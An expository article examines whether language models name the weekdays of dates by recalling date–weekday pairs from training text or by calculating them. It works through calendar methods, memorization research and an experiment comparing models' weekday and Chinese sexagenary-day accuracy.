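# Dates and Weekdays in Language Models: Recall from Training Text or Calculation

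## Two ways to name the weekday of a date

Fixed rules determine the weekday of every date in the civil calendar. Someone who wants to know the weekday of 4 October 1941 can look in an old diary, ask a person who remembers the day, or work it out with a little arithmetic. Many people now ask a chatbot, which may well reply at once, and correctly, that it was a Saturday, but it is much less clear how the chatbot arrived at that answer.

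A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), repeating this until an answer is complete. What it has learned is stored in billions of numerical weights, which have no labels showing what they do. The model could have learned to name that Saturday in two ways. Newspapers, diaries and histories print dates beside their weekdays, as in "Saturday, 4 October 1941", and the model may have learned this exact date–weekday pair. Or it may have learned a way to get from any date to its weekday, either from explanations of how calendars work or from regularities across a great many pairs.

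Recall means producing an answer from an association stored in training, without deriving it from the calendar's rules. Computation means deriving the answer from the date by steps that would also work for dates the model had never seen with their weekday. The last condition matters most, because a stored entry for 4 October 1941 gives the weekday of that date only, whereas a procedure that yields Saturday for that date also yields a weekday for 4 October 2741, which hardly any document mentions. A model that read a formula and a model that extracted one from examples are both computing if the steps carry over to new dates.

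Papers on language models distinguish recall from calculation in slightly different ways. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) contrasts recalling facts memorized in pretraining, the long first phase of training, with reasoning in several steps, and treats it as an open question whether the two use the same mechanisms inside the network. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization more narrowly, as reproducing a sequence of tokens almost exactly and succeeding only when the wording changes little. By that definition, a model trained on an English newspaper containing "Saturday, 4 October 1941" that later answered a question in Chinese about "1941-10-04" would be doing more than memorizing. For weekdays this is still recall, because the model has not used any rule of the calendar. Such a case could arise in *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes*,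 where Han and Liu (2026) ask models calendar questions in Simplified Chinese and use 1941-10-04 as one of the dates.

Han and Liu's experiment is also the most directly relevant to weekdays. They write that its results "suggest" recall rather than counting, which is as strong a claim as the results support.

### Quick answers and written working

A direct answer is one a model gives without writing out any reasoning first. Han and Liu obtained direct answers by instructing models to state only the fact and not to explain. For most of the models, the weekday answers were between 7 and 12 tokens long, about the length of the required answer format alone. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards its answer, and it can be thousands of tokens long.

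It is tempting to match these up, direct answers with recall and traces with computation. That would be a mistake in both directions.

A network can calculate internally without writing out any steps, so a quick answer is not necessarily a remembered one. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) examines this problem using MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. Models sometimes got a problem right with none of the reasoning trace available to them. They may have solved it internally or repeated a solution from their training data. To distinguish these possibilities, the paper edits the questions. If an edit changes the meaning, a model that reasons should change its answer, while a model that repeats a memorised solution should tend to give the old one. If the question is only paraphrased, the reasoning model should give the same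 answer, while the memorising model may get it wrong.

This test is weaker than it looks for weekdays, because a model that had memorized enough pairs of dates and weekdays would pass it by recalling a different pair. Changing 1941 to 1942 moves the right answer from Saturday to Sunday, but newspapers also printed "Sunday, 4 October 1942" at the top of the page.

A long trace also does not establish that a model computed anything. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that written thinking mainly helps models to recall facts that they have encoded but cannot produce directly, because writing out related details makes the fact easier to recall. Thinking can also combine several stored facts into an answer that the model has not stored. Both could happen with a date. Han and Liu examined the weekday traces of seven models and found that 90 to 99% of the traces name a known weekday formula.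 But a model can name a formula without carrying it out, and Han and Liu caution that a trace may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

### The arithmetic of the calendar

An ordinary year has 365 days, which is 52 weeks and one day. A date therefore falls one weekday later than it did the year before, or two weekdays later if there was a 29 February in between. For example, 4 October was a Wednesday in 1939, a Friday in 1940 (a leap year), a Saturday in 1941, a Sunday in 1942, a Monday in 1943 and a Wednesday in 1944 (another leap year).

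Every fourth year is a leap year, except that a year divisible by 100 is not one unless it is also divisible by 400, according to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Introduction to Calendars*. For example, 2000 had a 29 February, but 1900 did not.

A year can begin on any of seven weekdays and either has a leap day or lacks one, which makes only 14 possible year calendars. 1941 began on a Wednesday and had no leap day. The same is true of 2025, and a wall calendar for 2025 would serve for 1941 without a single correction. The two years lie 84 apart, which is three times 28, and 28 years is the period after which weekdays and leap years fall back into step, provided that no skipped leap year such as 1900 or 2100 gets in the way. Over 400 years even the skipped leap years repeat. That span contains 97 leap days and 146,097 days altogether, exactly 20,871 weeks, so the entire pattern starts again.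 4 October will be a Saturday in 2341 and again in 2741. Had there been any days left over, the full cycle would have lasted 2,800 years, as Wolfram's *DayOfWeek* notes; it is the manual page for a software function that computes the weekday of a date. (A chatbot with access to such a function has no need to recall or compute anything. The puzzle concerns models working unaided.)

The switch from the Julian calendar to the Gregorian removed ten days in October 1582 in Catholic countries and eleven in September 1752 in Britain and its colonies, but, as Wolfram points out, it did not interrupt the cycle of weekdays. In London, the day after Wednesday 2 September 1752 was Thursday 14 September. The only real complication is that between 1582 and 1752 the same written date fell on different weekdays in Paris and London, so a question about those years has no single answer until someone specifies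 the calendar.

### 4 October 1941 by two methods

The best-known way to calculate a weekday in one's head is the Doomsday method, which the mathematician John Horton Conway devised in 1973. It relies on certain easily remembered dates that all fall on the same weekday in any one year, called the year's "doomsday". These dates include the last day of February, 4 April, 6 June, 8 August, 10 October and 12 December. They are useful as anchors. An anchor is a date, or the start of a year, whose weekday one already knows and from which one can count to other dates.

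*Doomsday Algorithm* (1994), an online guide to the method, calculates twentieth-century doomsdays from the doomsday of 1900, which was a Wednesday. For 1941, the last two digits, 41, contain three twelves with 5 left over, and the 5 contains one 4. Adding 3, 5 and 1 gives 9, and subtracting a full week leaves 2. The doomsday of 1941 is therefore two days after Wednesday, which is Friday.

The method counts in twelves because twelve years move a date's weekday forward by fifteen days, one for each year plus three for leap days. Fifteen days is two weeks and one day, so each dozen years counts as a single step. Each leftover year adds another step, and the final 1 is the leap day among the leftover years.

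The rest is easy. 10 October 1941 was a Friday, so 3 October was a Friday as well, and 4 October was a Saturday.

The Julian Day Number gives an independent check. Astronomers number days in one unbroken series, starting from a day 0 in 4713 BC that was a Monday. 1 January 2000 has the number 2,451,545. From 4 October 1941 to that day there are 58 years of 365 days (21,170 days), 14 leap days between 1944 and 1996, and the 89 days from 4 October 1999 to New Year's Day, making 21,273. Subtracting gives 2,430,272 for 4 October 1941. Division by 7 leaves a remainder of 5, and if Monday is 0 then 5 is Saturday. (The same number, shifted by a constant and divided by 60, gives a day's place in the Chinese sixty-day cycle, which is why that cycle makes a good comparison for weekdays.)

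### From one entry per date to a full count

The Doomsday sum needs a handful of remembered facts, while the Julian Day Number needs almost none but uses far larger numbers. Other methods can rely even more on memory or on arithmetic, and we can lay out four routes that a model might take.

At one extreme, a model stores a separate entry for each date. It associates 4 October 1941 with Saturday and 5 October 1941 with Sunday, but nothing connects the two entries. It need not have learned what a leap year is, or even that Sunday follows Saturday, but it needs a very large number of entries. Han and Liu checked their calendar code against an independent version on every date from the start of 1900 to the end of 2100, and a model that only stored pairs would need 73,414 entries to cover the same span. In practice, it would have entries only for dates that its training text pairs with a weekday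 often enough for it to learn the pair, and it could only guess the weekday of any other date.

A model needs far fewer entries if it recalls the weekday of an anchor date and counts from there. Someone who remembers that the attack on Pearl Harbor came on Sunday, 7 December 1941 can find the weekday of 4 October that year without a formula. It was 64 days earlier, which is nine weeks and one day, so it was a Saturday. To do this, a model must have learned some well-known pairs of dates and weekdays, the lengths of the months, and how to move a few days along the week. It can then answer for dates as far from its anchors as it can count. If it knows the weekday of every 1 January, a hundred associations cover a century, but a date late in the year then requires a count of several hundred days or some shortcut through the months.

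A model that counts from a remembered date can get either that date's weekday or the counting wrong. In the weekday traces that Han and Liu graded, 63 to 90% of the date–weekday pairs that a model wrote down were correct, depending on the model, so a model can start from a false anchor. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the last step of the counting. Three models completed sentences such as "Two days from Monday is", for each of the seven weekdays and every interval from one to seven days. The Llama model got 86% right, the Qwen model 77% and the Mistral model 59%. These scores are well above the one in seven expected from guessing, but poor for such a small sum. There are only 49 such questions, few enough for a model to have learned the answers individually, so even this step, which looks the most like calculation, could be recall.

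A third possibility is to store codes for parts of a date and add them up. *How to Calculate the Day of the Week*, another guide to mental calculation, uses the formula

weekday = (Y + ⌊Y/4⌋ + B + M + D) mod 7

where Y is the last two digits of the year, ⌊Y/4⌋ is a quarter of Y rounded down, B is a number for the century, M is a code for the month and D is the day of the month. "Mod 7" means the remainder after division by 7, and here Sunday is 0. The code for October is 6 and the number for the 1900s is 1, so 4 October 1941 comes out as 41 + 10 + 1 + 6 + 4 = 62. The remainder is 6, which is Saturday. In leap years the codes for January and February drop by one, because ⌊Y/4⌋ has already counted a leap day that has not yet happened.

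To calculate a weekday this way, a model must have learned the twelve month codes, the four century numbers (which repeat every 400 years), the leap-year correction, and enough arithmetic to add five small numbers and take a remainder. It can then name the weekday of any Gregorian date, even one that no text has paired with a weekday, without having stored any complete date–weekday pairs.

The other extreme is a full day count from a date whose weekday is known. Iversen (2025), in *Using Simple Linear Models with Truncation to Determine the Gregorian Day*, counts from the first day of the Gregorian calendar, Friday, 15 October 1582. 4 October 1941 comes 131,111 days later, which is 18,730 weeks and one day, so it is a Saturday. This method also covers every Gregorian date. The model must know the weekday of one date and the rules for leap years and month lengths, and it must handle six-digit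 numbers accurately, because an error of a single day gives the wrong weekday.

### How much of each

The anchor route and the code route both combine recall with calculation, and the balance between the two can change without changing any answers. The ordinary version of Conway's method adds a number for the century, a number for the year and a number for the distance from the nearest doomsday date. Wollin (2026), in *Table-Based Encodings for Conway's Doomsday Algorithm*, keeps the century number but replaces most of the remaining calculation with tables, so the method relies more on memory.

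For 4 October 1941, a user of these tables subtracts 28 from 41 to get 13 and recalls the entry for 13, which is 1342. Its last digit, 2, is the year's contribution. The entry for October is 43. Adding its first digit, 4, to the day of the month, 4, gives 8, which becomes 1 after subtracting 7. With 3 for the century (Wednesday, counting from Sunday as 0), the total is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, Saturday again. This method avoids the division by 4, and by Wollin's tally it reduces the largest number in the year and month steps from 124 to 6, but the user must learn 32 entries: 4 for centuries, 12 for months and 16 for years.

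Iversen does the opposite, turning tables into arithmetic by fitting straight lines to them and dropping the fractions, so the user has no table to remember. An older formula of this type reproduces the month codes from March to December. It numbers the months starting with March as 1, multiplies the month's number by 2.6, subtracts 0.2, discards the fraction and takes the remainder on division by 7. October is month 8, which gives 20 and then a remainder of 6, the same code as in the table. The answer alone doesn't show whether a person memorised the code or calculated it.

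With practice, people also start to remember results they used to calculate. According to *Doomsday Algorithm*, after enough use of the method "you just start remembering things", such as that 4 July and Halloween always fall on doomsday. A network might also come to store the results of frequent calculations, but the human case is not evidence that it does.

It is therefore better to ask how much a model stores and how much it works out than to ask whether it recalls or computes, and the answer may differ between dates. The same model might have 7 December 1941 stored with its weekday, count back from it to reach 4 October 1941, and guess for 4 October 2741. By the definitions above, the second case counts as computation if the model would have succeeded without ever having seen that date beside its weekday, even though the anchor came from memory. The range of dates a model gets right helps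 show which route it uses. Stored pairs cover only dates that appear with their weekdays in the training text, and anchors help less the further a date lies from them, whereas a model that adds codes or counts days should be as accurate for 2741 as for 1941, apart from arithmetic errors.

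## Date and weekday pairs in training text

Which date–weekday pairs a model can recall depends on who writes weekdays next to dates, and for which dates they do it.

### Who writes the weekday next to the date

People do it in newspapers, diaries, blog posts, wall calendars and notices of concerts or meetings. Software does it automatically.

Email is the clearest case of text that pairs dates with weekdays. Every message has a header that gives the time it was sent, and mailing-list archives publish the headers with the messages. *I-D Action* (2024), an announcement from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has "Mon, 08 Apr 2024 23:48:33" in its header and repeats the date in its text as 2024-04-08. The weekday is optional. The programmer D. J. Bernstein gives "Sun, 31 Mar 1996 15:53:10 +0200" as an example of an email timestamp and shows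 that the "Sun" can be left out. Some mail servers add a missing weekday by default, including the one described in Oracle's *Sun Java System Messaging Server 6 2005Q4 Administration Guide*.

Web servers also date their responses. The early web standard reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Date/Time Formats* allowed three layouts, all beginning with the weekday. Servers must now use one of these, "Sun, 06 Nov 1994 08:49:37 GMT", according to *date format*, a page describing a test for web servers. Another, "Sun Nov 6 08:49:37 1994", comes from the C programming language. Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to software, prints the date in almost the same layout above each entry in a project's log.

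Browsers do not display server headers, so a corpus made from the visible text of web pages contains them mainly where programmers have pasted a server's response into a forum question or a manual.

### Why the copies agree

The date in that example, 6 November 1994, appears with its weekday in the encyclopedia's copy of the standard, in the server test, and in Docs.rs' *http date.rs*, a file of Rust code. None of these has anything to do with November 1994. Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training a model, but this would leave all three in place, since they share little except the standard's wording. The date 1 January 1970 is an even more extreme case of this repetition. Many computer clocks count from that day, and scripts all over the web contain "Thu, 01 Jan 1970" because a website can delete a cookie (a small record kept in the visitor's browser) by giving it an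 expiry date in the past.

Most pairs have no such single origin. A Glasgow newspaper, a soldier's diary and a later history of the war could each give 4 October 1941 as a Saturday without copying from one another, because each date falls on only one weekday. Sources give different figures for the population of a city or the size of a crowd, but they hardly ever give different weekdays for the same date. Time zones don't affect the pairing, because the date and the weekday change together at midnight.

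Technical standards add to the agreement. The email standard, which Resnick (2008), in *Internet Message Format*, brought up to date, is strict on this point. If a message includes a weekday, it "MUST be the day implied by the date", in the words of a copy of the earlier edition on Launchpad. The same rule applies to the feeds through which blogs and news sites announce new articles. A checking program for these feeds reports an error if the weekday is wrong, and the RSS Advisory Board's *Incorrect day of week* illustrates the error with "Sat, 31 Dec 1999", which was really a Friday. (The page has thereby put a false pair on the web.)

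Other false pairs come from typing errors and from dates written only in numbers. "04/10/1941" means Saturday 4 October in Britain and Thursday 10 April in the United States. But such errors are scattered, and the right weekday should easily outnumber the wrong ones for any date that appears with a weekday fairly often.

### How many copies it takes

According to *FictionalQA* (2025), the most widely corroborated result in this field is that repetition increases memorization. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports a 2022 finding that memorization grows faster than the number of copies, and that models seldom memorize text with few duplicates. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) instead found a log-linear rise, in which each doubling of the copies adds about the same amount until memorization levels off. *Hierarchical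 Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model's ability to reproduce the details of scholarly papers also levelled off, at roughly a thousand citations per paper.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide the best-controlled evidence in *Hubble*. They trained models from scratch on ordinary web text plus extra passages, each inserted 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the number chosen at random. Some passages were made-up biographies with details such as nationality, university and date of birth. After 16 copies, a model with 8 billion parameters (weights), trained on 100 billion tokens, could supply a missing detail nearly every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. The model did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. A bare question about a weekday is closer to the name-only prompt because it supplies only a date.

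Corpus size also matters, since models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the same passages less well than models trained on 100 billion. If only the ratio of copies to corpus size counted, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3. This is a crude extrapolation, and larger models need fewer copies. Most dates from the age of email probably appear with their weekdays often enough to pass such a threshold easily, but an uneventful date in 1911 may not.

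Two other results from Wei and colleagues make it more likely that models recall weekdays from training text. Memory of passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, so text seems to have to keep appearing to be remembered, and date–weekday pairs appear throughout training. When a biography appeared many times, the 8-billion-parameter model answered name-only prompts better if it had read paraphrases instead of identical copies. Date–weekday pairs also vary in wording, from "Sat, 04 Oct 1941" to "Saturday, October 4th, 1941".

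English word order makes recall harder, however, because the weekday normally comes before the date. Training on "Saturday, 4 October 1941" gives a next-token predictor practice in predicting a date from a weekday, but the question requires the reverse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that recall becomes harder when a question differs in phrasing and order from the text in which the model learned the fact. Rare facts were the most affected. Models had encoded facts from little-read Wikipedia pages nearly as often as facts from popular ones, but they were much worse at recalling them when asked. Chinese normally puts the weekday after the date, which may have made recall easier in Han and Liu's Chinese-language experiment.

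In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Recall quality followed an S-shaped curve, rising with model size and with how common the topic was in the training data. A formula combining these two variables explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families. If weekdays follow the same curve, a larger model should recall the weekdays of common dates slightly better than a small one, and those of moderately rare dates much better.

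Such formulas predict averages, and individual facts often depart from them. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through training and found that models forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times and learned others that had appeared ten times or fewer. A small model is also a poor guide to what a larger one has stored. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) compared two models trained on the same text in the same order. The 12-billion-parameter model had memorized 95.6% of the passages that the 70-million-parameter model had memorized, but these made up only 19.7% of all the passages the larger model had memorized.

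### Recited, reconstructed or recollected

A model can reproduce a text exactly without having memorized it. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied passages that the Pythia models, whose training data is public, could continue word for word for 32 tokens. In the paper's terms, a model recites a passage that occurs at least six times in the training data, such as a software licence. It reconstructs a passage that follows a predictable pattern, such as a numbered list, which it could do even if the passage had never appeared in training. It recollects any other passage that it reproduces. Recitation accounted for most of the reproduced text at every model size, but recollection grew from 4.49% in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest.

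A model could produce a weekday by recitation, reconstruction or recollection. It very likely recites "Sunday, 7 December 1941", the date of Pearl Harbor. It can reconstruct a conference programme that runs "Saturday 4 October, Sunday 5 October, Monday 6 October", because each line follows from the one before. If a weekday appears only in one published diary, the model would have to recollect it. The threshold of six copies does not apply to these pairs, because a date with its weekday is only a few tokens long.

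A model that has learned to continue the list of dates and weekdays in a conference programme has learned that the weekday moves forward by one whenever the date does. It needs the same rule to count from a date whose weekday is known.

In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) use a newer, experimental approach to distinguish memorization from learning. They point out that a model can count from 1 to 1,000 without having been trained on that exact sequence, so producing it isn't evidence of memorization. They therefore train one model on data that includes a given string and another on the same data without it. The string counts as memorized only if the first model predicts it better than the second ever does.

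For weekdays, this would mean deleting every sentence that gives the weekday of 4 October 1941, retraining the model and asking it which weekday that was. If the new model still answered "Saturday", and also got enough other deleted dates right to rule out luck, it must have worked the answer out from the rest of the calendar. Doing this for a large model would be very expensive, but it fits the definitions of recall and computation used here more closely than any other test.

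The method also changes how to interpret a high count. Ghosh and colleagues trained models on artificial languages with known grammars. The models could reproduce frequent strings well before other strings, but by the stricter test the frequent strings were the last to count as memorized, because the models could learn so much about them from other strings built by the same rules. Dates also follow shared rules, so a date and weekday pair might appear ten thousand times in a model's training text without the model depending on having stored it.

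### Room for 73,414 weekdays

Could a model store the weekday of every date from 1900 to 2100? A choice among seven possibilities takes log₂ 7, or about 2.81, bits. The whole table therefore takes

73,414 × 2.81 ≈ 206,000 bits,

which is about 26 kilobytes.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network can hold by training small networks on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no patterns, so a network can get better at predicting them only by memorizing them. To calculate how much a network had memorized, the researchers took the number of bits in the dataset and subtracted the number still needed to reconstruct it using the trained network. As they enlarged the dataset, this difference grew until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

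Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained with invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimated about 0.8 bits using random labels. The table below compares what each estimate implies for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 125 million parameters.

| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for the table | Share of GPT-2 small |
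|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 57,000 | 0.05% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 103,000 | 0.08% |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 258,000 | 0.21% |

Even if a network stored dates ten times less efficiently than the lowest estimate, the table would take up only about 2% of GPT-2 small. A model that had learned some of the calendar's rules would need far less space. For example, recording which of the 14 possible calendars applies to each of the 201 years takes about 765 bits.

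Storage capacity therefore doesn't rule out recall, but this doesn't show that any model has stored the table. The date and weekday pairs share the available space with whatever else the model memorizes from its training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a 32-gigabyte model trained on 7 terabytes of text. In their experiments with real text, networks memorized individual passages until they ran out of room, then began to learn general patterns instead. The calendar is a general pattern, so limited room could also lead a model to compute weekdays.

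The Chinese sixty-day cycle shows that a model with enough capacity to store a table of dates has not necessarily learned it. A table of sexagenary days for the same dates would take about 434,000 bits, less than half a percent of GPT-2 small's capacity on the lowest estimate. But none of the eleven models that Han and Liu tested for direct answers got more than 4% of sexagenary days right.

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features (patterns of activity inside networks, with labels for what seems to set them off), lists a feature in layer 6 of GPT-2 small with the label "dates with days of the week". This is weak evidence that the model stores the weekdays of dates. A user supplied the label, and the entry has no score for how well it fits and no examples of text that activates the feature. Even if the label is accurate, it only means that GPT-2 small can detect when a text gives a date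 with its weekday, which it could do without storing the weekday of any date.

### A count that nobody has published

Recall is more plausible for a date that often occurs with its weekday in the training text, but nobody appears to have published counts of these pairs for any open corpus.

The closest available evidence is a count of years. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted the phrase "In [year]" for every year from 1900 to 2100 in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second, although the data ran to the end of 2023. The counts give a rough idea of which years the text covers most, but writers can mention a year often without giving the weekdays of its dates, since a phrase like "In 1941"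 typically introduces a summary of events.

*Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) compared frequency with accuracy for years in the Japanese calendar. One of its two measures of frequency correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on a calendar arithmetic task (r = 0.996), and the other only moderately (r = 0.51). Both correlations are based on only four eras, which are too few to support a strong conclusion.

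*Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that can count phrases of any length, including dates with their weekdays, in a corpus of more than a trillion tokens. *MemoReason* (2026) used Infini-gram counts from the training mix of OLMo-3-7B-Think. Han and Liu tested a close relative of that model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, among other models, so researchers could compare counts and answers within one model family.

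The count would have to pair each of the 73,414 dates with all seven weekdays, including the wrong ones, in perhaps twenty ways of writing them, which makes about ten million searches. It should then add up the counts for the different ways of writing each pair, as *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) does for the different names of a country. It should also count "Saturday, 4 October" separately from "4 October, Saturday", since only the second gives the model practice in predicting the weekday from the date, as the question requires.

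The most useful comparison would be between neighbouring dates. The weekdays of 7 December 1941 and 9 December 1941 are about equally hard to calculate, but the first date must appear in print with its weekday far more often. If a model did consistently better on the more common date in many such pairs, this would be good evidence of recall. The effect could be hard to detect, though. *MemoReason* found no clear relationship (r = −0.10) between how frequent a document's original names were in the training data and how much harm replacing them did.

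Without a count, we can say only roughly which dates appear with their weekdays less often. Email and web headers have existed for only a few decades, so the pairs for 1941 must come mostly from newspapers, diaries, histories and online calendars. Earlier centuries left less text of every kind. Pairs for dates after the training cutoff come only from calendars, lists of holidays and schedules of future events.

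Programmers have created some exceptions. Many technical articles identify 19 January 2038, when many older computer clocks will reach the largest number they can store, as a Tuesday. Websites that want a cookie never to expire often give it the expiry date "Fri, 31 Dec 9999". A model that correctly names the weekday of that date may be recalling it from web code in its training text rather than calculating it.

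## The same dates on a seven-day and a sixty-day cycle

Counting date–weekday pairs in a corpus is one way to look for recall. Another is to ask a model for two facts about the same date that follow from the same arithmetic, one that people often write down and one that they rarely do. Han and Liu did this in November 2026 with the weekday and the day's place in the Chinese sixty-day cycle.

Han and Liu were studying BaZi, a Chinese form of fortune-telling that assigns signs to the year, month, day and hour of a person's birth. They wanted to find out which facts a program should calculate for a language model that discusses a BaZi chart. Of their 682 questions in twelve categories, 100 asked for the sexagenary day of a date, and models that answered directly got nearly all of these wrong. Han and Liu then added a control, asking the same models for the weekdays of the same 100 dates.

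### One count, two remainders

The sixty-day (sexagenary) cycle combines a cycle of ten "stems" with a cycle of twelve "branches". Both advance by one each day, and a day's name consists of one character for its stem and one for its branch. The first day, 甲子 (jiǎzǐ), recurs after sixty days because sixty is the lowest common multiple of ten and twelve. Chinese scribes dated days this way about three thousand years ago. Today, mainly astrologers and fortune-tellers use the sixty-day cycle.

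The weekday and the sexagenary day both follow from the Julian Day Number J:

weekday = J mod 7 (Monday is 0)

sexagenary day = (J + 49) mod 60 (甲子 is 0)

For 4 October 1941, J is 2,430,272, and the first formula gives Saturday. Adding 49 to J and dividing by 60 leaves a remainder of 21, which corresponds to 乙酉 (yǐyǒu).

Counting from an anchor gives the same results. The anchor in Han and Liu's reference table is 1 October 1949, which was a 甲子 day and a Saturday. 4 October 1941 came 2,919 days earlier, which is exactly 417 weeks, so it was also a Saturday. Those 2,919 days are also 48 rounds of the sixty-day cycle plus 39 days, and 39 places back from 甲子 is 乙酉.

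A model could answer both questions if it could count those 2,919 days and had both the weekday and the sexagenary day of the anchor date. If a model gives correct weekdays but not correct sexagenary days, it may lack a sexagenary anchor, be unable to convert a day count into one of sixty names, or have produced the weekday without counting days. Han and Liu favour the last explanation.

Careless counting would not produce correct weekdays alongside wrong sexagenary days. If a model uses a single count for both and miscounts by one day, for example by forgetting a leap day, it gets both wrong. The weekday stays right only if the count is off by a multiple of seven days.

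### Direct answers

Han and Liu tested eleven models whose weights anyone can download: six sizes of Qwen3, three later Qwen models, Gemma 4 and OLMo 3.1. The table gives the results for direct answers. In the model names, B stands for billions of parameters.

| Model | Weekdays right | Weekdays, corrected for guessing | Sexagenary days right | Near misses among wrong weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
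| Qwen3-0.6B | 9% | −6% | 0% | 33% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 7% | 2% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34% | 23% | 3% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49% | 41% | 3% | 76% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 50% | 0% | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 36% | 0% | 82% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 64% | 0% | 77% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 50% | 4% | 84% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84% | 81% | 4% | 75% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 73% | 69% | 3% | 96% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 60% | 53% | 1% | 62% |

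The two smallest models scored close to chance on both questions. The other nine correctly named between 34% and 84% of the weekdays but at most 4% of the sexagenary days. With only 100 dates, each weekday percentage could be off by up to ten points either way, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. For example, Qwen3-32B may not be worse than Qwen3-14B. The gap between the weekday and sexagenary scores is far too wide to be explained by sampling error.

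Part of the gap is luck, since a blind guess has one chance in seven of hitting the weekday and one in sixty of hitting the sexagenary day. The corrected column removes this part with a formula from educational testing, which Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains:

corrected score = R − W/(C − 1)

R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of choices. The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses at random among all the choices. With seven choices, random guessing gives on average one right answer for every six wrong ones, so the formula subtracts one point for every six wrong answers. Qwen3-4B's 34 right answers become 34 − 66/6 = 23, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's 84 become 84 − 16/6, or about 81. The best score on the sixty-day cycle, 4, becomes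 4 − 96/59, or about 2.

The assumption is not true of these models. Frary points out that people who can rule out some of the choices guess better than chance, so corrected scores do not estimate what anyone would have scored without guessing. Most of the larger models' wrong weekdays were near misses, so they were not picking at random either, and Qwen3-4B does not necessarily "know" 23 of the 100 weekdays. The correction is still good enough to show that lucky guesses account for only a few points of a gap that ranges from about 30 to 80 points.

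Han and Liu found that both characters were wrong in 76 to 92% of the wrong sexagenary days, depending on the model. Random guessing would give 84.7%. A model that could follow the ten-day cycle of stems but lost track of the branches would often get one character right, so the models had little or no ability to follow even the ten-day and twelve-day cycles. Those cycles are not much longer than a week, which counts against the idea that sixty names are harder to handle than seven beyond the lower chance of a lucky guess.

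When Han and Liu put the right answer in the question, every model copied the weekday correctly every time and the sexagenary day at least 93% of the time, so the answer format doesn't explain the models' errors either.

In another version of the test, the models received only an anchor, in a reference table that stated the sexagenary day of 1 October 1949 and explained how to count from it. Direct answers stayed between 0 and 3% right. Han and Liu also added a weekday anchor to the weekday questions, and the changes in accuracy among the nine larger models ranged from a 10-point drop (Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from 84 to 74%) to a 17-point gain (Qwen3-4B, from 34 to 51%). A model that was counting days from an unreliable anchor should have improved with a reliable one, but most improved little or not at all.

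Weekday scores rose with size among the Qwen3 models up to 14B, which fits either recall or computation. Larger models memorize more. On a pure memory task in the same study, which covers the traditional poetic names of the sixty stem–branch pairs (such as "spring water" for 乙酉), Qwen3's score rose from 2% at 0.6B to 92% at 32B. But larger models also tend to be better at arithmetic.

### What the models wrote when they could reason

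Han and Liu also let the models reason before answering, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Gemma and one of the OLMo models did not produce usable reasoning in the required format, so all the evidence from open-weight models in this test comes from the Qwen family. The two smallest Qwen models stayed near chance, and the table shows the other seven.

| Model | Weekdays right | Sexagenary days right | Sexagenary days right, anchor supplied | Traces with the correct day count, anchor supplied |
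|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62% | 2% | 9% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 1% | 17% | 51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 0% | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 2% | 29% | 39% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93% | 2% | 45% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 97% | 61% | 95% | 99% |

Reasoning raised every model's weekday score, by between 13 and 40 points. It did nothing for the sexagenary scores of the first five models.

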